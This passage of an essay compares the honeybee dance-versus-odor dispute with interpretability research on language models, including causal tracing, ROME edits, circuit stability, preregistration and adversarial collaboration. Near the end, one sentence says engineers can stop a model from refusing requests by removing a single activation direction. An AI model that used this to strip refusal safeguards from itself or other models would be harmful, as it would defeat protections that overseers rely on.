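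In this model, the two explanations seem mostly to describe one mechanism at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues were right that individual neurons follow simple rules, but the evidence from Llama counts against calling the collection unordered. The researchers had to set the circular features to ten times their natural strength to steer Llama reliably, which suggests that later layers also use other information.

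The evidence for the helix is weaker for operations other than addition. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) and on dividing by 5 (4.55 against 5.24). Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to that operation. A model could use circles to add and still multiply mainly by partial rules.

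By 2026, researchers were treating the two papers as complementary. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* cites both as evidence that general language models represent numbers on several circles.

Models can also add by writing out their working. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gave one model its own written working for 100 sums and had it finish. The model got 89 right when given all of the working and 19 when given only the first two thirds, so the text affects the answer. The researchers also looked for an internal signal for carrying a one, by searching for a group of directions and by copying short stretches of activations between runs. Neither attempt supported a simple account of carrying, though they note that this doesn't show the information is absent.

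### Recalling a fact

OpenAI's GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) proposed that the model retrieves such facts in the MLPs of its middle layers as it processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. The rival view is that these layers have no special role, because the model spreads each fact over many layers or keeps different facts in different places.

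Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs.

1. Run the model on the normal prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it becomes less likely to say "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its saved value.

effect of the activation = P("Seattle") in run 3 − P("Seattle") in run 2

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

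To check this, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP so that the model recalls a different fact about a subject, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Edits generalized best to reworded prompts when they targeted the last token of the subject in the middle layers, close to where tracing had found its strongest effects. The researchers took this as confirmation, but the same result would occur if the middle layers were a good place to write a new fact, even if the model stored the old one elsewhere.

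#### Does tracing show where to edit?

The two possibilities make different predictions about individual facts, because tracing can point to different layers for different facts. If a fact's location determines where an edit works, edits should succeed most at the layers where that fact's tracing effect is strong. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, using ROME at nine layers.

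| Used to predict the success of an edit | Variation explained |
| --- | --- |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Tracing added almost nothing to predictions of editing success. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13).

These figures alone overstate the case, because ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the test with other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and with other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much of it unexplained, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

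#### What the result refutes

Hase and colleagues refute the assumption that engineers can learn where to edit a fact by tracing it. They also weaken the argument that a successful edit confirms the fact's location, since edits elsewhere succeeded almost as well.

These findings don't refute the tracing results. Restoring certain activations brings back the right answer, so those activations carry information about the fact. Hase and colleagues accept this and conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions.

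An edit can change a model's answer without touching the place where the model keeps the fact, because the layers all add their outputs to the same residual stream. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four middle layers each add 1 unit in favor of "Seattle". An edit that makes another layer add 10 units in favor of "Paris" will change the answer, although the original four contributions are still there. This example is simplified, since real layers also respond to one another.

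Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. The results from GPT-J are compatible with that conjecture, but they undermine the use of tracing to choose which layer to edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found a case in which such edits at random locations changed a model's behavior as effectively as retraining the whole model. In that case, a successful edit is about equally likely whether the behavior is located at the edited location or elsewhere (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

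#### Later results

Tracing results are less stable than a single map of average effects suggests. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These few examples show that tracing does not always locate a fact in the same layer.

The form of the knowledge also affects which layers matter most. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in several models. Effects peaked in earlier layers when the prompt stated a rule as a formula or in words, and in middle layers when it applied the rule to a particular case.

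Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, show that an edit can also change how a model reaches its answer. They edited facts in Gemma 2 2B and examined the edited model with a dictionary of features trained on the unedited one. The median score for how much of the model's computation the dictionary captures fell by about 0.3 for the edited facts and hardly at all for related facts. Part of the new answer therefore seems to come from activity that the original features don't describe well, as one would expect if the edit had overridden the old mechanism instead of changing a fact stored in it.

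They also took features that had appeared only after an edit and activated them in the unedited model. Activating the top 5% of these raised the logit of the new answer by about 10, compared with 6 for the same number of features chosen by their overall influence. The features that had disappeared after the edit were no better than influential ones for suppressing the old answer. So comparing a model before and after an edit seems to reveal more about how it produces the new answer than about where it stored the old one.

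Some researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to select seven adjacent layers in each model, such as layers 2 to 8 in Llama 3.1 8B. This may work well, since Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer matters a great deal. But trying edits at each layer is a more direct way to find the best ones.

### Do both mechanisms usually turn out to be present?

These three disputes give only limited support to the idea that both sides in such disputes always turn out to be partly right. That was the outcome for the bees, which use both dance and odor, and for Claude, which uses two routes from Dallas to Austin.

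| Dispute | Why both sides had evidence | Do two mechanisms share the work? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning from examples | They measured different abilities, and the two kinds of head overlap | Roughly equally in the smallest model, but apparently not in larger ones |
| Addition | They described many of the same neurons at different levels | Not clearly, since the two look largely like one mechanism |
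| Factual recall | Tracing and editing answer different questions | The experiments did not test this |

The dispute over learning from examples is the only one where models seem to use a mixture of the proposed mechanisms, and how much each contributes depends on the size of the model, the stage of training and the measure of success. In the dispute over addition, the two explanations look more like equivalent descriptions of one mechanism. In factual recall, where tracing locates a fact depends on the fact and the wording, but this is a variation in location, not in how much two mechanisms each contribute.

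The cases that researchers write about may also make mixtures of mechanisms seem more common than they are. A dispute lasts when both sides keep finding evidence, which is more likely when both mechanisms exist. If one explanation is wrong, researchers may drop it before anyone writes a comparison.

The claim that both mechanisms are present is also easy to make after the fact. It becomes testable when it specifies how much each mechanism contributes, as the combined model of list retrieval did. For induction and function-vector heads, the natural test is to remove each kind alone and then both together. If the two kinds can replace each other, removing both should do more damage than the two separate removals combined. Yin and Steinhardt's key ablations always spared the strongest heads of one kind, so they don't show how much induction heads contribute when no heads are removed.

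## How researchers settle on an explanation too early, and what helps

Researchers have less reason to test an explanation against a rival once their field has accepted it, even if nobody has run that test yet. Most biologists accepted that recruited bees use the dance to find food before any experiment had cleanly separated the effect of the dance from that of odor. They turned out to be right, and knowing that makes the early evidence look stronger than it was.

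### How the dance became an accepted fact

Von Frisch's 1950 book in English spread his findings, and textbooks soon presented the dance hypothesis as fact. Wenner and Wells believed it when they began their own research. By 1973, when von Frisch shared a Nobel Prize, the dispute had largely ended and Wenner was withdrawing from active bee research. Gould published the lamp experiment in 1975.

The biologists who sided with von Frisch had reasons beyond his fame, since smell alone could hardly explain the results of the tilted-hive experiment. But much of their evidence, including the fan and step experiments, fitted both the dance and the smell explanations. His Nobel Prize added no evidence, and it probably made doubting him riskier.

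Scientific training also affected what each side tried to explain. Von Frisch came from experimental physiology and asked what an individual bee could do and how evolution had favored the ability. Wenner had studied mathematics and statistics, and he described the whole hive in terms of probabilities and simple conditioning. A few recruits at the wrong plate could easily look like minor errors to von Frisch and part of the main result to Wenner. Von Frisch also had allies in young fields such as sociobiology and the study of animal minds, who had their own reasons to welcome the idea that bees communicate.

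### Suppressed dissent or useful criticism

Wenner and Wells told their side in *Anatomy of a Controversy*. The historian of science Douglas Allchin reviewed the book for the SHiPS Resource Center (1994), which serves science teachers. According to Allchin, Wenner and Wells complained that colleagues mostly ignored their negative results, that others suppressed their papers and replies, and that funders denied them grants. This is mainly their own testimony. They did reach other biologists at the height of the dispute, since *Science* published their challenge in 1967 and another of their papers in 1969, and *Nature* published a third in 1973. But these publications can't confirm or rule out their complaints about grants and unpublished replies.

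Criticism also seems to have improved the experiments. Allchin notes that later studies adopted many of Wenner's controls, although colleagues had criticized Wenner at the time. The clearest example is Gould's experiment, which answered the objection about forager odor and included Wenner's training procedure as one of its conditions. Without the critics, researchers would probably have had no reason to paint over a bee's ocelli. The field may have both learned from its critics and treated them badly, but the learning is easier to verify because it is visible in the published designs.

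Wenner kept his view after the evidence turned against it. In 1999, UC Santa Barbara's *Bee Researcher Challenges Prevailing Theories* reported that he still credited odor rather than the dance. He argued that searching bees never succeed without an odor cue, so supporters of the dance explanation "can never be certain" that recruits relied on the dance. But even if every successful recruit needs a scent, that does not explain why Gould's recruits favored the station the dance indicated over others with the same scent.

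Wenner blamed the disagreement on graduate training, in which students join an established researcher's laboratory and absorb its assumptions. That may well happen, but it isn't evidence about bees. Allchin observes that Wenner and Wells applied this diagnosis only to their opponents. They also assumed that the explanation had to be either dance or odor, and not both, so they took every sign that odor mattered as evidence against the dance.

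### Circuits that change with the prompts

Interpretability researchers often publish a circuit after studying one model with one set of prompts. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how training produces mechanisms, points out that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, we typically don't know whether it exists in the next larger model, in a copy trained from another random seed, or earlier in training. The easiest check is to test the circuit in the same model with different prompts.

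Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared circuits by

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

Two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 have an overlap of 72/128, or 0.56. The table gives averages over the models and tasks.

| What the researchers changed | Overlap between circuits | How often a circuit's answer differed from the model's |
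| --- | --- | --- |
| Random resampling of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Rewording | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling the same prompts mattered more than rewording them, which is odd. Part of the reason may be that the researchers reworded the prompts for only two of their three tasks, leaving out subject-verb agreement. On that task, the circuits they found in one of the Llama models disagreed with the model about three quarters of the time, so the omission probably makes the last row look better.

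The researchers traced some of the instability to the model itself. The exact measured effect of each connection in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its average. Estimates from a fast approximation that many researchers use instead varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average. The resulting circuit also depended on the search settings. On one task, changing two settings produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical one.

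The circuits in that comparison had between 3 and 33 connections, so a few differences change the overlap a lot. On two of the three tasks, every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and few researchers would publish such a circuit as an explanation. The low overlaps are therefore better evidence that automatic searches can be unreliable than that published explanations are usually wrong.

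Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap over at least 100 resamplings is above 0.8. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89% of their connections.

#### One task, several circuits

Unstable results can also reflect how the model works. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts built from different sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none across groups.

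A single circuit averaged over all the prompts would describe neither group well. When the researchers took a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence and patched it in another, the model came to favor singular verbs. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because several templates shared each circuit, so there may be far fewer circuits than templates.

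They also propose defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This could help engineers predict where an intervention will work. But it would make it true by definition that a circuit explains its task, so researchers would still need to ask how much of the behavior they set out to explain falls within that task.

Some apparent instability comes from the measurements. One common score is

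unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's effect / full model's effect|

where the effect is how far the preference for the right answer moves between two contrasting prompts. Suppose the full model's effect on one pair is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21. The circuit is off by only 0.20, but its score is 20, where 0 is perfect. Wu and colleagues found that scores this bad usually came from prompts on which the model itself showed almost no effect.

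They also improved the search. The usual method scores an activation by changing the input gradually from one prompt to the other, then multiplying the activation's total change by the output's average sensitivity to it. Suppose an activation stays at 0 during the first half of the change and rises to 1 during the second, while the output's sensitivity is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second. The average sensitivity is 2, so the usual score is 1 × 2 = 2. The new method multiplies within each step and adds the results, giving 0 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 0. This is right because the activation changed only when the output was insensitive to it. Across four models and three tasks, circuits found with the new method were at least as stable under resampling as those found with the usual method, and often more stable.

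#### Keeping only the stable parts

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, make the results of a search more stable by running any existing search method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeping only the parts that it selects almost every time. In their standard setup for image models, each subset leaves out each example with probability 0.6, and a part has to appear in more than 95% of runs. If someone replaced one example, 60% of the subsets would not contain it and would give the same result. The part's frequency could therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, and it would still appear in more than half of the runs.

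This guarantee covers a change to one example, but with larger datasets the method can guarantee stability against up to 59 changes. It takes only about 2.4 times the computing time of a single search. On the indirect-object task, the stable circuit needed 13% of GPT-2 small's connections to answer every prompt correctly, while an ordinary circuit needed 30%.

The results for image models are harder to interpret. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% correctly, while the stable circuits classified 94% correctly. But the researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score on crocodiles. The circuits were also right on many photographs that the network got wrong, so they weren't reproducing the network's behavior on those photographs.

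Anani and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both cite the resampling study as evidence that rewording has large effects, but in the study's published figures, rewording has the mildest effect of the three changes. Even people who study unreliable results can quickly spread a stronger version of a result than the one published.

#### Repeating a study

Getting the same result on new prompts is a form of replication, and replication alone cannot separate rival explanations. Other scientists repeated von Frisch's early experiments and got the same results, but those results would also be expected if the foragers' odor, not the dance, had been attracting the recruits.

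*The Story is Not the Science* (2026) has AI agents replicate ten well-known interpretability results and evaluates the work by running the code as well as reading the report. Its checklist covers coherence, reproducibility and whether the result generalizes. Using agents should make replication take much less work. But the agents are given the original hypothesis and a possible method, so a successful replication mostly shows that the evidence can be reproduced, and a rival explanation may predict the same evidence. When Stander and colleagues repeated the permutation study, the useful step was looking for patterns the original explanation did not predict.

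### Several working hypotheses

In 1890 the geologist Thomas Chamberlin advised scientists to develop several hypotheses at once, so that they would not become attached to one. In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt added a procedure of listing the alternatives, carrying out an experiment that would eliminate at least one, and repeating.

Wenner and Wells recommended this method, but their own work shows how it can fail. They compared dance alone with odor alone and gave less attention to the combination, although von Frisch had always included smell in his account. They also became attached to a hypothesis despite knowing the method.

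Researchers studying how language models retrieve items from a list set a better example. They tested three mechanisms, allowed for mixtures, and separately examined answers that matched none of their predictions. These two cases are too few to show that researchers who list more hypotheses reach better conclusions on average. The advice is still sound, because nobody can design a conflict experiment with only one hypothesis.

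### Predictions registered in advance

Researchers who have seen their results can usually find some prediction that fits. To prevent this, they can register their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. The best evidence that registration matters comes from psychology. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared ordinary articles with articles that journals had accepted from a registered plan before the results were known. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered ones. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose the registered format for riskier hypotheses, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

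Interpretability has few comparable tests. A pilot study had already supported the 223 claims that He and colleagues registered, so registration could not show that they had picked difficult claims or the right rival explanations.

Registering predictions is also less useful for exploratory work. The researchers who studied rhyming in Claude expected it to improvise and found signs of planning instead. They could hardly have registered a prediction about features they hadn't yet found. It would make more sense to explore first and then register a prediction for new poems.

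### Experiments designed by opponents

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each side. The best-known recent example compared two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, which the theory's supporters locate mainly toward the back of the cortex. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays an important role in this.

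Leading supporters of both theories helped write the protocol, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Depending on the group, the researchers recorded blood flow in the brain, magnetic fields outside the head, or electrical activity from electrodes already implanted in epilepsy patients' brains. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analyzed the data.

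| | Integrated information theory predicts | Global workspace theory predicts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the brain represents the image | Best at the back of the cortex | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Category in both areas, but orientation clearly only at the back |
| Activity while the image is visible | Continues at the back until the image disappears | A prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Continuing activity at the back, and a prefrontal burst only at the start |
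| Synchronized activity | Sustained, within the back of the cortex | Brief, between the prefrontal cortex and areas that recognize the image | The registered measure supported neither |

The missing second burst is strong evidence against that prediction of the workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern, even though 123 of them responded when the image appeared and the same analysis found the full pattern at about ten electrodes elsewhere. The failure to find sustained synchrony is weaker evidence against integrated information theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where one end of the connection should have been. A second, exploratory measure found brief links to the prefrontal cortex, as the workspace theory predicts.

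Ferrante and colleagues declined to choose between the theories. They had tested each theory's claim about where in the brain consciousness occurs, so its supporters could revise that claim and keep the central idea. Supporters of integrated information theory read the results as confirming that the back of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness.

The quarrel began before the final paper appeared. The team presented its first results in June 2023, and the press covered them widely. That September, 124 scholars signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, as Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* reported. The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works* suggests that the press coverage prompted the letter. The advance agreement on a test had committed only the researchers who took part.

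Even so, the collaboration was useful because it identified specific failures of both theories that their supporters had agreed would count as failures. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a later assessment, identifies the limits of the measurements as the main lesson. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan further tests in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

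This approach should be easier in interpretability, where opponents can study the same model and repeat an intervention exactly. When Makelov and colleagues argued with Wu, Geiger and colleagues about misleading patches, one group counted how often the name the model ranked higher changed, and the other measured how much the margin between the names changed. Agreeing on a measure beforehand would have removed that part of the disagreement, though not all of it.

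### Slower communication

Some philosophers have asked whether scientists can share results too quickly. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between two methods. Each scientist tests whichever method currently looks better, then updates on their own results and those of their neighbors in a network. If early bad luck makes the better method look worse to everyone, nobody tests it again, so the mistake is never corrected. Communities reached the right answer more often, though more slowly, when each scientist heard from only a few others.

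Suppose, as a simplified example, that a new method works 60% of the time and the old one 50%. Each of five teams tries the new method ten times and abandons it if it succeeds fewer than five times.

| | Chance that all five teams abandon the better method | Chance that at least one does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each team uses only its own ten trials | about 1 in 8,000 | 60% |
| All teams pool their 50 trials and abandon it if fewer than half succeed | 6% | 6% |

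Separate teams are more likely to make some mistake, but at least one almost always keeps using the better method, and the others can learn from it later.

In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found that limiting communication helps only in a small range of cases, when the methods are nearly equal, the samples are small and there are few scientists. In easier cases, sharing everything is about as reliable and much faster.

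The model also leaves out the most useful thing Gould did, which was to run an experiment where every recruit counted for or against both explanations. The simulated scientists test only the method they favor. One of their methods is also better than the other, while bees use both dance and odor. Zollman found that stubborn opinions can protect diversity as well, but that a community with both stubborn members and little communication may disagree for too long. Wenner's later career suggests that a single stubborn critic can hold out even when everyone has access to the results. For most disputes about mechanisms, it seems better to share results quickly and make sure someone is still testing the less popular explanation.

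### The cost of doubt

A field can't test every conceivable rival explanation and still move on to other questions, because a rival that takes a minute to think of may take years to test. The consciousness study's results came more than two years after its protocol. In one of He and colleagues' tests, ruling out every pair of heads took over a thousand times as many interventions as showing that some larger set was enough.

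Doubt is worth pursuing when it leads to a different, testable prediction. The objection that recruits may be responding to forager odor met that standard, and Gould tested it. The objection that there may always be some unmeasured odor meets it only if the person who raises it predicts where the bees will go.

How much testing is worthwhile also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that an explanation has an 80% chance of being right, and that acting on it gains 10 units if it is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. Acting now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 units on average. A perfect test would raise that to 8, so the test is worth at most 1 unit. If a mistake would lose 100 units instead, with the same 80% chance of being right, acting without a test would be worth −12 on average. Not acting would be worth 0, so the test is worth up to 8.

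Rival explanations sometimes lead to the same practical choice. A beekeeper who wants bees to visit a clover field can give them clover-scented syrup, because smell helps recruits find food under either explanation. Engineers can also stop a model from refusing requests by removing one direction from its activations, without knowing what the direction represents. Williams and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and intervene in different contexts.

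An intervention that is useful in one context may not be useful in another, as the patch meant to promote plural verbs shows. An engineer who relies on an unsettled explanation should test the intervention on the kinds of prompts it will be used on, and keep a list of the remaining rival explanations. If the intervention later fails, that list is the first place to look for the reason.
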